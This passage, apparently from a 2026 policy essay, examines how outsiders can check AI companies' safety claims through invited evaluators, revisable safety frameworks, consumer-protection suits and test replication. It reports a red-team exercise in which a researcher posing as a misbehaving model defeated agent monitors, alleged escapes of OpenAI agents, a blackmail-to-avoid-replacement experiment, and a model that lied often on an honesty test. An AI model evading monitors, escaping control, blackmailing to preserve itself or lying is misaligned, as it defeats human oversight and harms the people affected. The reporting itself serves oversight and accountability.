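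The Associated Press gives both accounts of the firings in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The three researchers dispute OpenAI's version and accuse the company of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said he had been told the problem was how he communicated with METR, and he replied that talking to METR was his job. In a joint letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the firings had discouraged open disagreement on safety. OpenAI maintains that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

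Outsiders can't determine who is right without knowing what the researchers shared and what the policies said. A company needs to control its secrets, and an employee can break a legitimate rule while talking to a legitimate evaluator. But even if OpenAI was entirely justified, the dismissals may make other employees more cautious about what they tell METR. A company that wants its evaluators to learn the truth could reduce this effect, with little downside, by stating in its agreement with them which subjects employees may discuss and whom employees should ask when in doubt.

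### Whether an invited evaluator can be strict

The sharpest criticism of Amodei's plan came within days of his essay. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it isn't independent, it has too few staff, and Anthropic could revoke any authority it has at any time.

Gyges questions METR's independence, quoting its disclosure that some of its staff "have strong social ties to employees of AI companies". METR also works in a shared research center that hosts some of those employees. Gyges notes that an auditing firm would generally consider an accountant conflicted if they had lived with or dated the people they were auditing, and he suspects METR would have to withdraw under such a rule.

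Anthropic says that evaluators need expertise, shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate, and shouldn't depend on it financially or operationally. These criteria don't cover friendships between evaluators and the company's staff. Anthropic is also working with more than one organization, including SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. METR meets the financial criterion better than Accenture, which has a business partnership with Anthropic to help other companies adopt Claude. The partnership may hardly affect a company as large as Accenture, but the people running the partnership would not welcome a harsh report.

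Evaluators who work inside a company may also come to see things its way. Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors is less reassuring than he may have intended. After the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to review its bank supervision. His 2009 report described a culture of excessive deference to banks, and one person he interviewed said that capture had set in within three weeks on the job. METR, which works inside companies only by invitation, lacks the legal authority those supervisors had.

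METR's record so far is better than this would predict. It published the criticism of Anthropic's survey in May and the difference between the public and private reports in November, after its longest stay. Earlier in 2026, a METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors its AI agents for severe misbehavior. Playing the part of a misbehaving model, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. METR added that the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they could also have read the researcher's notes and brainstorming, so current models would find the same thing very hard. Both findings are useful, and probably nobody could have reached them from outside Anthropic.

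This record is short and covers only one company, while its chief executive was publicly asking for scrutiny. The harder test will come when METR wants to publish something that could delay a profitable release.

Gyges's point about staffing is well supported. Two and a half people worked for eleven weeks, or about 28 person-weeks, on a question that METR's own staff could not fully agree about. More money would help, but METR has to hire from the same small group of experts as the companies, which can pay far more. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, told reporters that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Repeatability, which the Gujarat system gained from its second visits, is what an assessment based on private interviews and redacted data most lacks.

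METR's strongest reply is Cotra's argument that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can, partly so that outsiders can judge the evaluators. If a team evaluates a company and publishes only a verdict, outsiders can't tell whether the team was competent or just friendly. She also thinks it is premature to talk of "verifying" companies' safety claims, because most of them are too vague to be true or false. In her view, an evaluator should produce new evidence about risk instead of grading the company's argument.

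She is right about what readers need, but the November assessment shows that the company controls much of it. Where publication would reveal real secrets, a second evaluator could examine the same unredacted evidence and state publicly whether it agrees. For this to work like the repeat measurements in Gujarat, someone other than Anthropic or METR would have to choose the second team. A government institute such as AISI could make that choice without any new law, if Anthropic agreed to give the team access.

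### What an invitation costs a hollow company

A company with no real safety work could still get a brief review under weak terms. It could give the evaluator its own documents and a few days with the model, and keep the right to block publication. This would take some staff time and perhaps a fee. If the review was bad, the company could withhold it and try another evaluator.

Employee-like access is much more dangerous for such a company, because the evaluator can compare what it says in public with what its staff write in private. Redaction rights lower the danger without removing it. In the earlier invented example, a review cost $5 million, a hollow company had an 80% chance of a bad finding, and a reputation for safety was worth $50 million. If redactions reduce the damage from a bad finding to x million dollars, the review still deters the hollow company as long as

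5 + 0.8x > 50, or x > 56.

An evaluator may do a company serious damage by publishing "we think this company is misleading you", even with every supporting detail redacted, but it almost certainly can't if it has to leave out that conclusion too.

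## Pledges and safety frameworks that can be rewritten

METR could compare Anthropic's progress with a factor of two because Anthropic had put that number in its safety framework. Developers' frameworks contain many promises like "if a model can do this, we will do that". Outsiders can hold a company to such a promise only while it is in force, and the company can usually change it.

### How a pledge binds a company

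A useful pledge names a condition and an action, such as "if our model could help a novice make a biological weapon, we won't release it without strong safeguards". If the company releases the model without those safeguards, employees, customers and journalists can see that it broke its word. Quek calls this embarrassment a tied-hands cost. A written pledge may also become evidence in court.

But a company that finds a promise too expensive doesn't have to break it openly. It can rewrite the promise, or decide that its model hasn't met the condition. Let D be the cost of doing what it promised. A company that cares only about money will keep its word if

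D < the cost of the cheapest way out.

Suppose a company's pledge requires a three-month delay that would cost $300 million. Breaking the pledge would cost $500 million in lost trust, but rewriting it beforehand, with a thoughtful explanation, would cost only $100 million. The company will rewrite it, and a larger penalty for breaking it would not change that decision. A notice period could help by keeping the old text in force for three months after the company announces a change, so that rewriting it would come too late to avoid the delay.

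### One clause in Anthropic's policy

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on July 8, and Anthropic still listed it as current on December 2. One clause applies when Anthropic is ahead of its competitors.

| Question | Answer in version 3.4 |
|---|---|
| What is the trigger? | Anthropic has or will imminently have a "highly capable" model, with "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one |
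| Who decides that this has happened? | Anthropic; its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, have the final say on risk assessments |
| What must Anthropic do? | Delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained |
| When can it stop delaying? | When it has that argument, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
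| Who can change the text? | The same two people propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees |
| How much notice must it give? | None; it must publish the new text by the day it takes effect |

A second clause requires a delay if every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument and Anthropic's own protections are weaker. Neither clause covers the case where a competitor is close behind and has poor safeguards, which may be the most likely one. Anthropic could delay in that case, but it wouldn't have to.

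The policy includes some checks. Employees can report violations anonymously, at least 200 of them see each risk report unredacted, and about once a year an outside reviewer examines whether Anthropic followed its main procedures. That reviewer could find out whether the required people approved a decision, but not whether the decision was sound.

A model counts as "highly capable" if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic keeps a public log of changes to its policy, so readers can follow this threshold through 2026.

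| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 10 | Anthropic determines that Claude Opus 4.6 can't fully replace an entry-level researcher, the threshold at the time, but says this is getting harder to rule out |
| February 24 | Version 3.0 drops that threshold and keeps a higher one: AI that compresses two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| April 2 | Version 3.1 specifies that this means progress in AI's abilities, not researchers' productivity |
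| July 8 | Version 3.4 specifies that steady or slowing progress doesn't count, even if it would have been far slower without AI |
| November 9 | Anthropic says Mythos 5.2 hasn't met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| November 10 | Anthropic tells investors that it has met the threshold, based on its overall progress and what it expects from future models |

The last two statements can both be true, even though they look contradictory. As Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading.

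The February change is the hardest to defend, since it removed a threshold two weeks after Anthropic had said that reaching it was getting hard to rule out. The later changes settled real ambiguities, and Anthropic would hardly have announced in November that it had reached the threshold if it had been redefining it to avoid doing so. The announcement alone didn't require a delay, because the clause also depends on competitors. But a week later, OpenAI released a model that it rated "High" for AI self-improvement, which makes it difficult to argue that no competitor is close.

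### Scores for the White House and Seoul commitments

In July 2023, seven AI companies made voluntary commitments to the Biden White House, and eight more joined them in September. According to Akin Gump's *White House Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional AI Companies* (2023), they promised to test products internally and externally before release, guard against insider threats, label AI-generated content and share information about risks. O'Brien and Miller reported in July that the commitments called for outside oversight but did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

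*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), by Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang and colleagues, scored 16 companies, including Apple, which had joined in 2024. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, but the average was a little over half. The average for protecting model weights, the files someone would need to steal to copy a model, was 17%, and 11 companies got zero. The scores are based on what companies had disclosed, so a zero could mean poor security or good security that the company never described. They are therefore better evidence that outsiders couldn't check the promises than that companies broke them.

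At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below thresholds they would set themselves. Lily Stelling, Malcolm Murray and colleagues graded the twelve resulting frameworks on 65 criteria in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). The scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and a company that copied the best practice from every framework would have scored only 52%. Most frameworks lacked a numerical limit on acceptable risk. The grades measure only what companies wrote, so a company could score well and still ignore its framework.

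### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a team to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It made an unusually specific promise to dedicate 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to this work over four years. In May 2024, the team's two leaders left and OpenAI dissolved it. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that the team had sometimes struggled for computing power. Jeremy Kahn then reported in Fortune, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power and that the team never got close to the promised 20%.

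Kahn's sources were anonymous, though Leike's public statement supports them. Although the promise contained a number, outsiders couldn't check it because they didn't know how much computing power OpenAI had or how it would count the team's share. People inside OpenAI were reportedly unsure as well. The words "to date" also made the promise smaller than it sounded. If OpenAI's computing power doubled every year, a fifth of the 2023 amount would be 10% of the total after one year and 2.5% after three. OpenAI could have shown whether it was keeping the promise by publishing the team's share every quarter.

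### Arguments about what a rule means

OpenAI admitted that its safeguards against misalignment for GPT-5.3-Codex might not appear to meet its own framework. Gallagher writes that the model's "High" rating in cybersecurity should have triggered these safeguards. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require them only if a model could also work autonomously for long periods. But it also said it had no robust way to measure that ability.

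Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, both concluded that the text wasn't ambiguous. OpenAI may still have intended the meaning it claimed, since companies do write rules badly. But under OpenAI's reading, the safeguards depended on a condition that nobody could reliably test. No independent body could settle the question before the release, so OpenAI's interpretation prevailed.

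A numerical rule makes this kind of dispute easier to judge. In August 2025, xAI published a framework under which it wouldn't deploy a model that lied more than half the time on an honesty test called MASK. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied 71.9% of the time. xAI said the threshold didn't apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher answers that losing control of a model is arguably a bigger danger when it acts on its own, as coding agents do. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, lied 49% of the time. This resembles the Gujarat auditors' readings just under the legal limit, though a single score is weak evidence.

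Precise rules also make small failures visible. In 2024, Anthropic reported that it had finished a round of tests three days past its policy's three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months, explaining that rushed tests were worse. The explanation is reasonable, and the public could judge it because the original policy had set a specific deadline.

### The retreat from promises to pause

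The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 *AI Safety Index* reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had "weakened or voided" pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached danger thresholds. Its outside reviewers called this a "moving goalpost". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* cautions that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. Still, anyone can check the report's claim by comparing the old and new texts of the pledges.

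Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models" capable of catastrophic harm unless adequate safeguards were in place. Since February 2026, Anthropic has presented many of the strongest measures as recommendations for the whole industry, and says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, allowed the company to continue developing a model only if its risk after safeguards was "high" or lower. Under the 2025 version of the *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the higher "Critical" level needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risks during development. OpenAI also added a line, highlighted by Fortune (2025), saying that if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI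 would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, and it promised to announce any adjustment and to remain more protective than the competitor.

Google DeepMind's 2024 framework provided for putting a model on hold or adding other protections if the model reached a warning threshold before its safeguards were ready. In the 2025 version, the company said its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

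Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for rewriting its safety framework. It argued that the world may be less safe if one careful developer stops while careless ones continue. Its thresholds had also turned out to be more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't establish that the risk was high either. Anthropic also said that a single company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements, citing a RAND report that called one very high standard of security against theft "currently not possible".

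Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gave another reason for it. According to Gallagher, he said the old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous abilities. Karnofsky doesn't believe this led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions. But a burdensome pledge can evidently distort the measurements that are supposed to trigger it.

The old pledge was also weaker than many people thought. It had an exception that, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, at first covered only an "extreme emergency". In 2024 Anthropic broadened it to allow weaker safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, acknowledged that people could easily have thought the commitment was firm and unilateral, and that "Anthropic is responsible for that".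 A commenter on the same post argued that the policy was clearly presented as unconditional.

Williams and Freund at first viewed Anthropic's rewrite of its commitments rather negatively but came to see it more favorably. Anthropic kept its existing protections, introduced regular risk reports, and dropped a promise that Williams and Freund already doubted it would honor. They worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the added transparency.

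An honest retreat is better than a false promise. But competition was well known in 2023, so it better explains why the pledge was hard to keep than why Anthropic made it. What Anthropic learned about how hard risks are to measure is a stronger reason for changing thresholds, though it could equally have justified more caution. This is a reason for outsiders to give little weight to any company's promise to make a large sacrifice years from now.

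By contrast, Anthropic announced on November 30, 2026, that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). In July, the Future of Life Institute had complained that companies supported a pause only if their competitors stopped too. Anthropic's action is narrower, since a company can pause general releases and continue developing models. It is still better evidence than a pledge, because it can cost the company sales immediately. As with the delay of the first Claude, the cost depends on whether Anthropic had a model ready to sell. It also depends on how long the pause lasts and what competitors release in the meantime.

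### Early and late joiners of a climate program

From 1995 to 2000, American electric utilities could join Climate Challenge, a voluntary program, by agreeing with the Department of Energy to limit their greenhouse gas emissions. *Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality* (Delmas and Montes-Sancho, 2010) found no significant difference overall between the emissions reductions of participants and other utilities. But early joiners did more to cut emissions than late joiners, whose cooperation was mostly symbolic. The early joiners tended to face more political pressure in their states and to have closer ties to the industry's trade association.

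An average can easily hide such a difference. In an invented program, 40 early joiners cut their emissions by 6% and 60 late joiners of the same size increase theirs by 4%. The average change is

(40 × −6% + 60 × 4%) / 100 = 0%.

The program attracted some serious companies, but the average doesn't show this. Late joiners get the same public credit as early ones.

AI safety frameworks fit this pattern only loosely. Anthropic published the first one in 2023. xAI released its full version six months after its deadline, then disregarded a threshold within a week. But Anthropic also dropped its pledge to pause, so adopting a framework early doesn't guarantee that a company will stay committed when that becomes harder.

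### The 2026 White House accord

The six companies in the White House accord of September 29, 2026 signed it together, so they can't be compared by when they joined. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* describes four layers of oversight, including internal and external audits and scrutiny by company boards. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the accord advocated steps similar to his proposal for evaluators who work inside companies.

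webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reports that the signatories left open the possibility of turning the accord into law. For now, as Kanchwala, in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, notes, it creates no legally binding rules. A company that ignores it risks embarrassment and perhaps the president's anger, but not a fine.

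The accord improves on the 2023 commitments in one respect, by giving outside auditors a definite role, although each company picks its own. Its best feature may be the deadlines the companies accepted in December. After December 31, any journalist can ask each of the six companies to name its auditor, and a refusal would be informative. It will be much harder to find out whether the auditor was thorough.

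### Whether talk can lead to action

Lars Thøger Christensen, Mette Morsing and Ole Thyssen defend ambitious promises about corporate social responsibility (CSR) in *CSR as Aspirational Talk* (2013). They argue that announcing ideals a company doesn't yet live up to may help it improve, because employees and critics can hold it to its words. If critics treat every gap between words and practice as hypocrisy, companies may promise only what they already do.

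Anthropic makes a similar case for its own policy. It says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first version, and that this version pushed Anthropic to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, which it began using in May 2025. This is plausible, though Anthropic might have built such filters anyway to avoid a disaster involving its product.

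One of Anthropic's newer goals is easier to check. In February 2026, it gave itself until January 1, 2027 to develop a method of finding ways around its chemical and biological weapons filters that worked at least as well as everyone in its bug bounty program combined. The program pays outsiders to find these workarounds. Anthropic had only "moderate confidence" that it would succeed. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that it met the goal on October 6, after comparing an automated system with bounties it had run from April to September. The goal wasn't binding, but it had a deadline and a test that Anthropic could have failed. The main weakness is that Anthropic judged the result itself.

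Even an independent judge could confirm only that Anthropic did the work, not that announcing the goal caused it. Better evidence would be a budget that grew after the announcement, or internal messages in which employees used the public goal to win an argument about resources. Researchers could also compare companies that made a pledge with similar ones that didn't, though the companies that pledged may already have been more willing to do the work.

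According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026), Anthropic plans to produce a policy framework on the pace of AI development by January 15, 2027. Publishing a document on time would be easy. If the framework included a limit that slowed Anthropic's own research, and Anthropic kept to it, that would be good evidence that the talk had led to action.

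### Why an escape clause favors the insincere

Suppose a pledge to delay is worth $50 million in reputation, has a 50% chance of being triggered, and would then require a delay costing $60 million. A sincere company would accept the delay, so its expected cost is $30 million. A hollow company would rewrite the pledge instead, at a cost of $20 million in criticism, so its expected cost is $10 million. Both will make the pledge, and it costs the sincere company more, so it fails as a signal, which must cost sincere companies less than hollow ones.

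Now suppose the old text stays in force long enough that a company can't avoid the delay by rewriting it, and breaking the pledge would cost $200 million. The hollow company will still make the pledge, because an expected cost of $30 million is less than $50 million. But if the condition is met, it will delay too, because delaying costs less than breaking the pledge. Outsiders still can't tell which company is sincere, but both will delay.

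## Legal penalties for false safety claims

A company that rewrites a pledge before it comes due usually breaks no law. A false statement about how its models behave or how it tests them is legally riskier, because American consumer law forbids deceptive claims about any product.

### What makes a claim deceptive

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, has used much the same test for deception since 1983. A statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect what the consumer buys or does. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone.

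A company also needs a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. If it says tests show its chatbot is safe for teenagers, it must have tests that show this. Samuel Levine, then the FTC's head of consumer protection, told Axios (2024) that companies' claims about AI have to be "truthful and substantiated".

Omissions can also be deceptive. The FTC has warned AI companies that they can deceive customers about data collection "by inclusion or by omission", according to MediaPost's *FTC Warns AI Companies To Keep Privacy Promises*. But a company has no general duty to publish every bad result. If it runs ten tests and reports only three good ones, it is at legal risk mainly when its wording implies that those three are typical.

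The law treats general praise, such as a company calling its model "a joy to work with", differently from specific claims. Lawyers call such praise puffery, and courts assume that no reasonable buyer would rely on it.

Because the test is meant to protect buyers, it is poorly suited to false claims about the largest risks. Someone who wants a model to write marketing emails may not care whether it could help a terrorist make a pathogen, so a false statement about that risk might not be material. In January 2025, FTC staff wrote that speculation about human extinction was "well beyond the FTC's immediate concerns".

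### Why vague wording is safer

A developer could describe its internal testing in either of these ways:

| | "We test our models with safety in mind" | "Our staff review every alert from a test within 15 minutes" |
|---|---|---|
| What a reader learns | Almost nothing | A procedure and a deadline |
| Who could honestly say it | Nearly any developer | One with staff on duty day and night |
| What would prove it false | Hard to say | A log of alerts that waited an hour |
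| Legal risk | Low | Considerable if staff fall behind |

The second sentence is more informative because evidence could contradict it, which also makes it riskier to publish. A careful company might believe it and still be wrong, for instance if a software fault had delayed some alerts.

The FTC's case against Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text, depended on the company's claim that the tool was "98 percent accurate". Independent testing found a much lower rate, as Inside Privacy reports. The FTC alleged that the company had trained the underlying model only to classify academic writing, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2025). The FTC would have had a harder case against a vague claim such as "impressively accurate".

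Investors also have difficulty suing over general statements. In 2023, a US appeals court refused to let shareholders sue Goldman Sachs as a group over statements such as "integrity and honesty are at the heart of our business". The court found the statements too general to match the specific misconduct that later came to light.

Vague wording isn't a complete defense, because in context readers may take a slogan as a promise. Florida, the first state to sue OpenAI, opened its June 2026 complaint with a screenshot of ChatGPT's parental control policy, which included the words "Built with safety in mind". Florida then wrote "Not so", News From The States reports. OpenAI could argue that the slogan is too vague to be false, but Florida could argue that parents reading about parental controls would expect them to work.

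### The federal inquiry

On September 30, 2026, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible safety risks from their products (Walker, 2026, *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*). Two weeks later, it sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil subpoenas about potential consumer protection violations, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*.

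Each FTC subpoena ran to more than 50 pages and asked for marketing materials and documents on security incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). The agency can use these to compare what a company advertised with what it knew at the time, which outsiders can almost never do.

Curi (2026), in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, reports that the FTC then demanded testimony from Anthropic executives on October 26. Neither company answered Axios' request for comment when the FTC confirmed the inquiry. Anthropic has told investors that it expects disproportionate government scrutiny, and that the inquiry could bring significant costs and force changes to its models' design. FTC Chair Andrew Ferguson has accused AI companies of frightening the public to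 win rules that would keep out smaller competitors.

Subpoenas gather evidence before possible litigation, so they don't show that either company deceived anyone. Anthropic's complaint about disproportionate scrutiny also matters for deterrence, because the threat of punishment gives companies little reason to be accurate if they expect the government to punish its critics whether or not their claims are true.

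### The suits against OpenAI

On October 14, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. The states allege that ChatGPT has given dangerous medical advice and encouraged suicide and violence, and that OpenAI misled people into thinking it tests the product adequately, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect, as quoted in *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

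*Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety* (Stan, 2026) reports that the state wants $10,000 for each violation and another $10,000 for each one that hurt an older or disabled person. The state also wants a court to stop OpenAI from testing its most advanced models until outside monitors confirm that the safeguards work. Such a ban would probably cost OpenAI far more than most fines.

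A later suit deals more directly with claims about internal safety work. California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on November 16, alleges that OpenAI told the public it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments. The state says this was misleading because OpenAI broke its own internal policies and ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped before they attacked Hugging Face in July.

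Barmann (2026) reports in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* that OpenAI said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. OpenAI also said it takes such incidents seriously and has worked constructively with the state. If other labs have the same problem, OpenAI may not have been unusually reckless, but its assurances about monitoring could still have been false. OpenAI's logs and internal messages should help a court decide.

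California says OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office during the investigation that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. The state also accuses OpenAI of withholding details about the full set of incidents, so even a subpoena may not quickly reveal what a company knows.

### New laws with small fines

California's SB 53 closes part of the gap in consumer law. It prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their frontier models, whether or not the statements affect a purchase. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. New York's RAISE Act has similar rules. The EU's AI Act penalizes developers of general-purpose models for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to the European Commission's requests for information.

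According to News From The States, ChatGPT was bringing in $2 billion a month around the time of Florida's suit. At that rate, OpenAI would earn the maximum fines in very little time:

| Law | Maximum fine | Time for ChatGPT to earn it |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 22 minutes |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 22 minutes; 65 minutes |
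| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | About 11 days |

SB 53 treats a company as a large developer only if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million, so a single maximum fine would be at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. Only the European fine increases with the size of the company.

Enforcement of SB 53 also depends on what a company's framework says, and a vaguer framework gives watchdogs fewer grounds for complaint. The Midas Project alleged in February that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards its framework required. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was "confident in our compliance".

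Penalties under older consumer laws can be much larger because courts can count thousands of violations. A California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of surgical mesh, at $1,250 for each of about 242,000 violations.

### What earlier enforcement achieved

| Company | Disputed claim | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Delphia, investment adviser (2024) | It used AI and its clients' data to choose investments | $225,000 |
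| Global Predictions, investment adviser (2024) | It was the "first regulated AI financial advisor" | $175,000 |
| Workado (2025) | Its detector was 98% accurate | No fine; an order to stop making claims without evidence |
| DWS, German fund manager (2023 and 2025) | It took environmental and social factors into account throughout its investing | $19 million in the US, €25 million in Germany |
| Volkswagen (2016 and 2017) | Its diesel cars were clean | A settlement of up to $14.7 billion and a $2.8 billion criminal fine, both in the US |

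The US Securities and Exchange Commission brought the two AI cases against investment advisers, and fines of that size would have little effect on larger AI companies. In the DWS case, German prosecutors objected even to the vague boast that environmental and social principles were part of the company's "DNA". Volkswagen paid so much partly because it had installed software that detected emissions tests and reduced emissions during them. Its penalties covered illegal pollution as well as false advertising.

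A ban on a false claim can reduce a company's revenue even without a fine. In *Demand for "Healthy" Products* (2017), Anita Rao and Emily Wang studied four products whose makers had stopped making false health claims after settling with the FTC. Monthly revenue fell by between 12% and 67%. The claims had evidently increased sales, and a company that only has to stop making such a claim keeps the money it already earned from it.

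AI companies also appear to change their products under legal pressure. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that some chatbot companies have begun changing their policies to prepare for possible investigations. OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August 2026, two months after Florida sued, though the timing doesn't prove that the suit prompted the release. Common Sense Media, a watchdog group, found that some of the new protections don't work as intended.

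### Whether penalties produce truth or silence

Lyon and Maxwell's model predicts that fear of punishment can silence fairly good companies. Research on shareholder lawsuits gives this some support. In *Shareholder Litigation and Changes in Disclosure Behavior* (2009), Jonathan Rogers and Andrew Van Buskirk studied companies that faced 827 class actions over what they had told investors. After the suits, the companies gave investors less information, and there was no sign that its quality had improved. Many of the companies were in trouble, which may also have led them to say less, but their lawyers would probably have recommended saying less anyway.

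Protecting honest statements, by contrast, seems to encourage companies to make more of them. A 1995 US law made it harder to sue companies over forecasts that prove wrong. Marilyn Johnson, Ron Kasznik and Karen Nelson (2001) found that technology and drug companies published more forecasts in the following year, and that these were no less accurate. The increase was larger among companies at greater risk of lawsuits, which suggests that the law was at least partly responsible.

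SB 53 has a protection of this kind. Its ban doesn't apply to statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances. Suppose a careful company is 95% sure that its detailed account of its testing is right. There is a 50% chance that someone would discover an error, which would cost it $200 million. The expected cost of publishing is

0.05 × 0.5 × 200 = $5 million.

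If the details would bring in only $3 million more in sales than a slogan, the careful company will publish the slogan. If a good-faith rule lowers the cost of an honest error to $20 million, the expected cost falls to $0.5 million and it will publish the details. A hollow company that knows its account is false gets no protection, so it still expects to lose 0.5 × $200 million = $100 million. Raising the fine for everyone would deter more lies, but it would also make the careful company more likely to choose the slogan.

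A good-faith rule could reward a company for not looking too closely at its own work. The statement must also be reasonable, which should prevent the worst cases, since a company that never checked its logs would struggle to defend a claim about them.

Someone also has to discover which statements are false, and employees are often best placed to do so. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, 2010) examined 216 cases of alleged fraud at large American companies. Employees brought 17% of the cases to light, compared with 7% for the Securities and Exchange Commission. In health care, where whistleblowers can claim part of the money the government recovers, employees brought 41% to light. But 82% of the employees whose names were public said their company had fired them, pushed them out or significantly changed their duties. At DWS, the former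 head of sustainability made the public accusations after the company had dismissed her.

Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments to SB 53 narrowed which whistleblowers it protects from retaliation. The law covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who happens to see a false claim may not qualify. It also covers only reports to certain people, such as the attorney general, federal authorities and managers. Reports to an outside evaluator like METR aren't covered, even at companies where METR works.

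Extending the protection to all employees, and to evaluators the company has invited, would probably improve the accuracy of safety claims more than raising SB 53's maximum fine would. The chance of being caught would rise most for companies that knowingly lie, since their employees have something to report. Some employees would reveal trade secrets or make mistaken accusations, which is a reason to protect reports to an official or an evaluator before reports to the press.

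### What a lie costs a hollow company

A company that does no real safety work faces almost no legal risk for saying that it cares deeply about safety. If it makes a specific false claim worth $50 million and faces only one maximum fine of $1 million under SB 53, it comes out $49 million ahead even if the state is certain to catch it.

Under a law like the one Arkansas is using, whether a lie is profitable depends on how the court counts violations. With a 50% chance of detection and a penalty of $10,000 per violation, the lie becomes unprofitable above 10,000 violations. A court could easily reach that number by counting each user who saw the claim, but not by counting each published sentence.

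## Evidence that can be checked without trusting the company

Catching a false safety claim has usually required an employee willing to talk, a subpoena, or an evaluator the company let in. Outsiders can check a few kinds of claim themselves, though most of these checks still require trusting someone.

### Running the test again

Repeating a test on a model with open weights requires less trust than any other check. The developer of such a model has published the numbers that determine its behavior, so anyone can run it on their own machines, where the developer can't interfere. They also need the code for the test. In 2025, Anthropic published the code for an experiment in which models at a fictional company could blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced, so outsiders can run it on any model they can access.

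An outsider may need only a few hundred runs to check a developer's test result. Suppose a developer reports that its model misbehaves in 1% of runs, but the true rate is 5%. If an outsider runs the test 300 times and challenges the figure after 8 or more bad runs, they will catch the error about 98% of the time. If the true rate is 1%, they will wrongly challenge the developer about 1% of the time.

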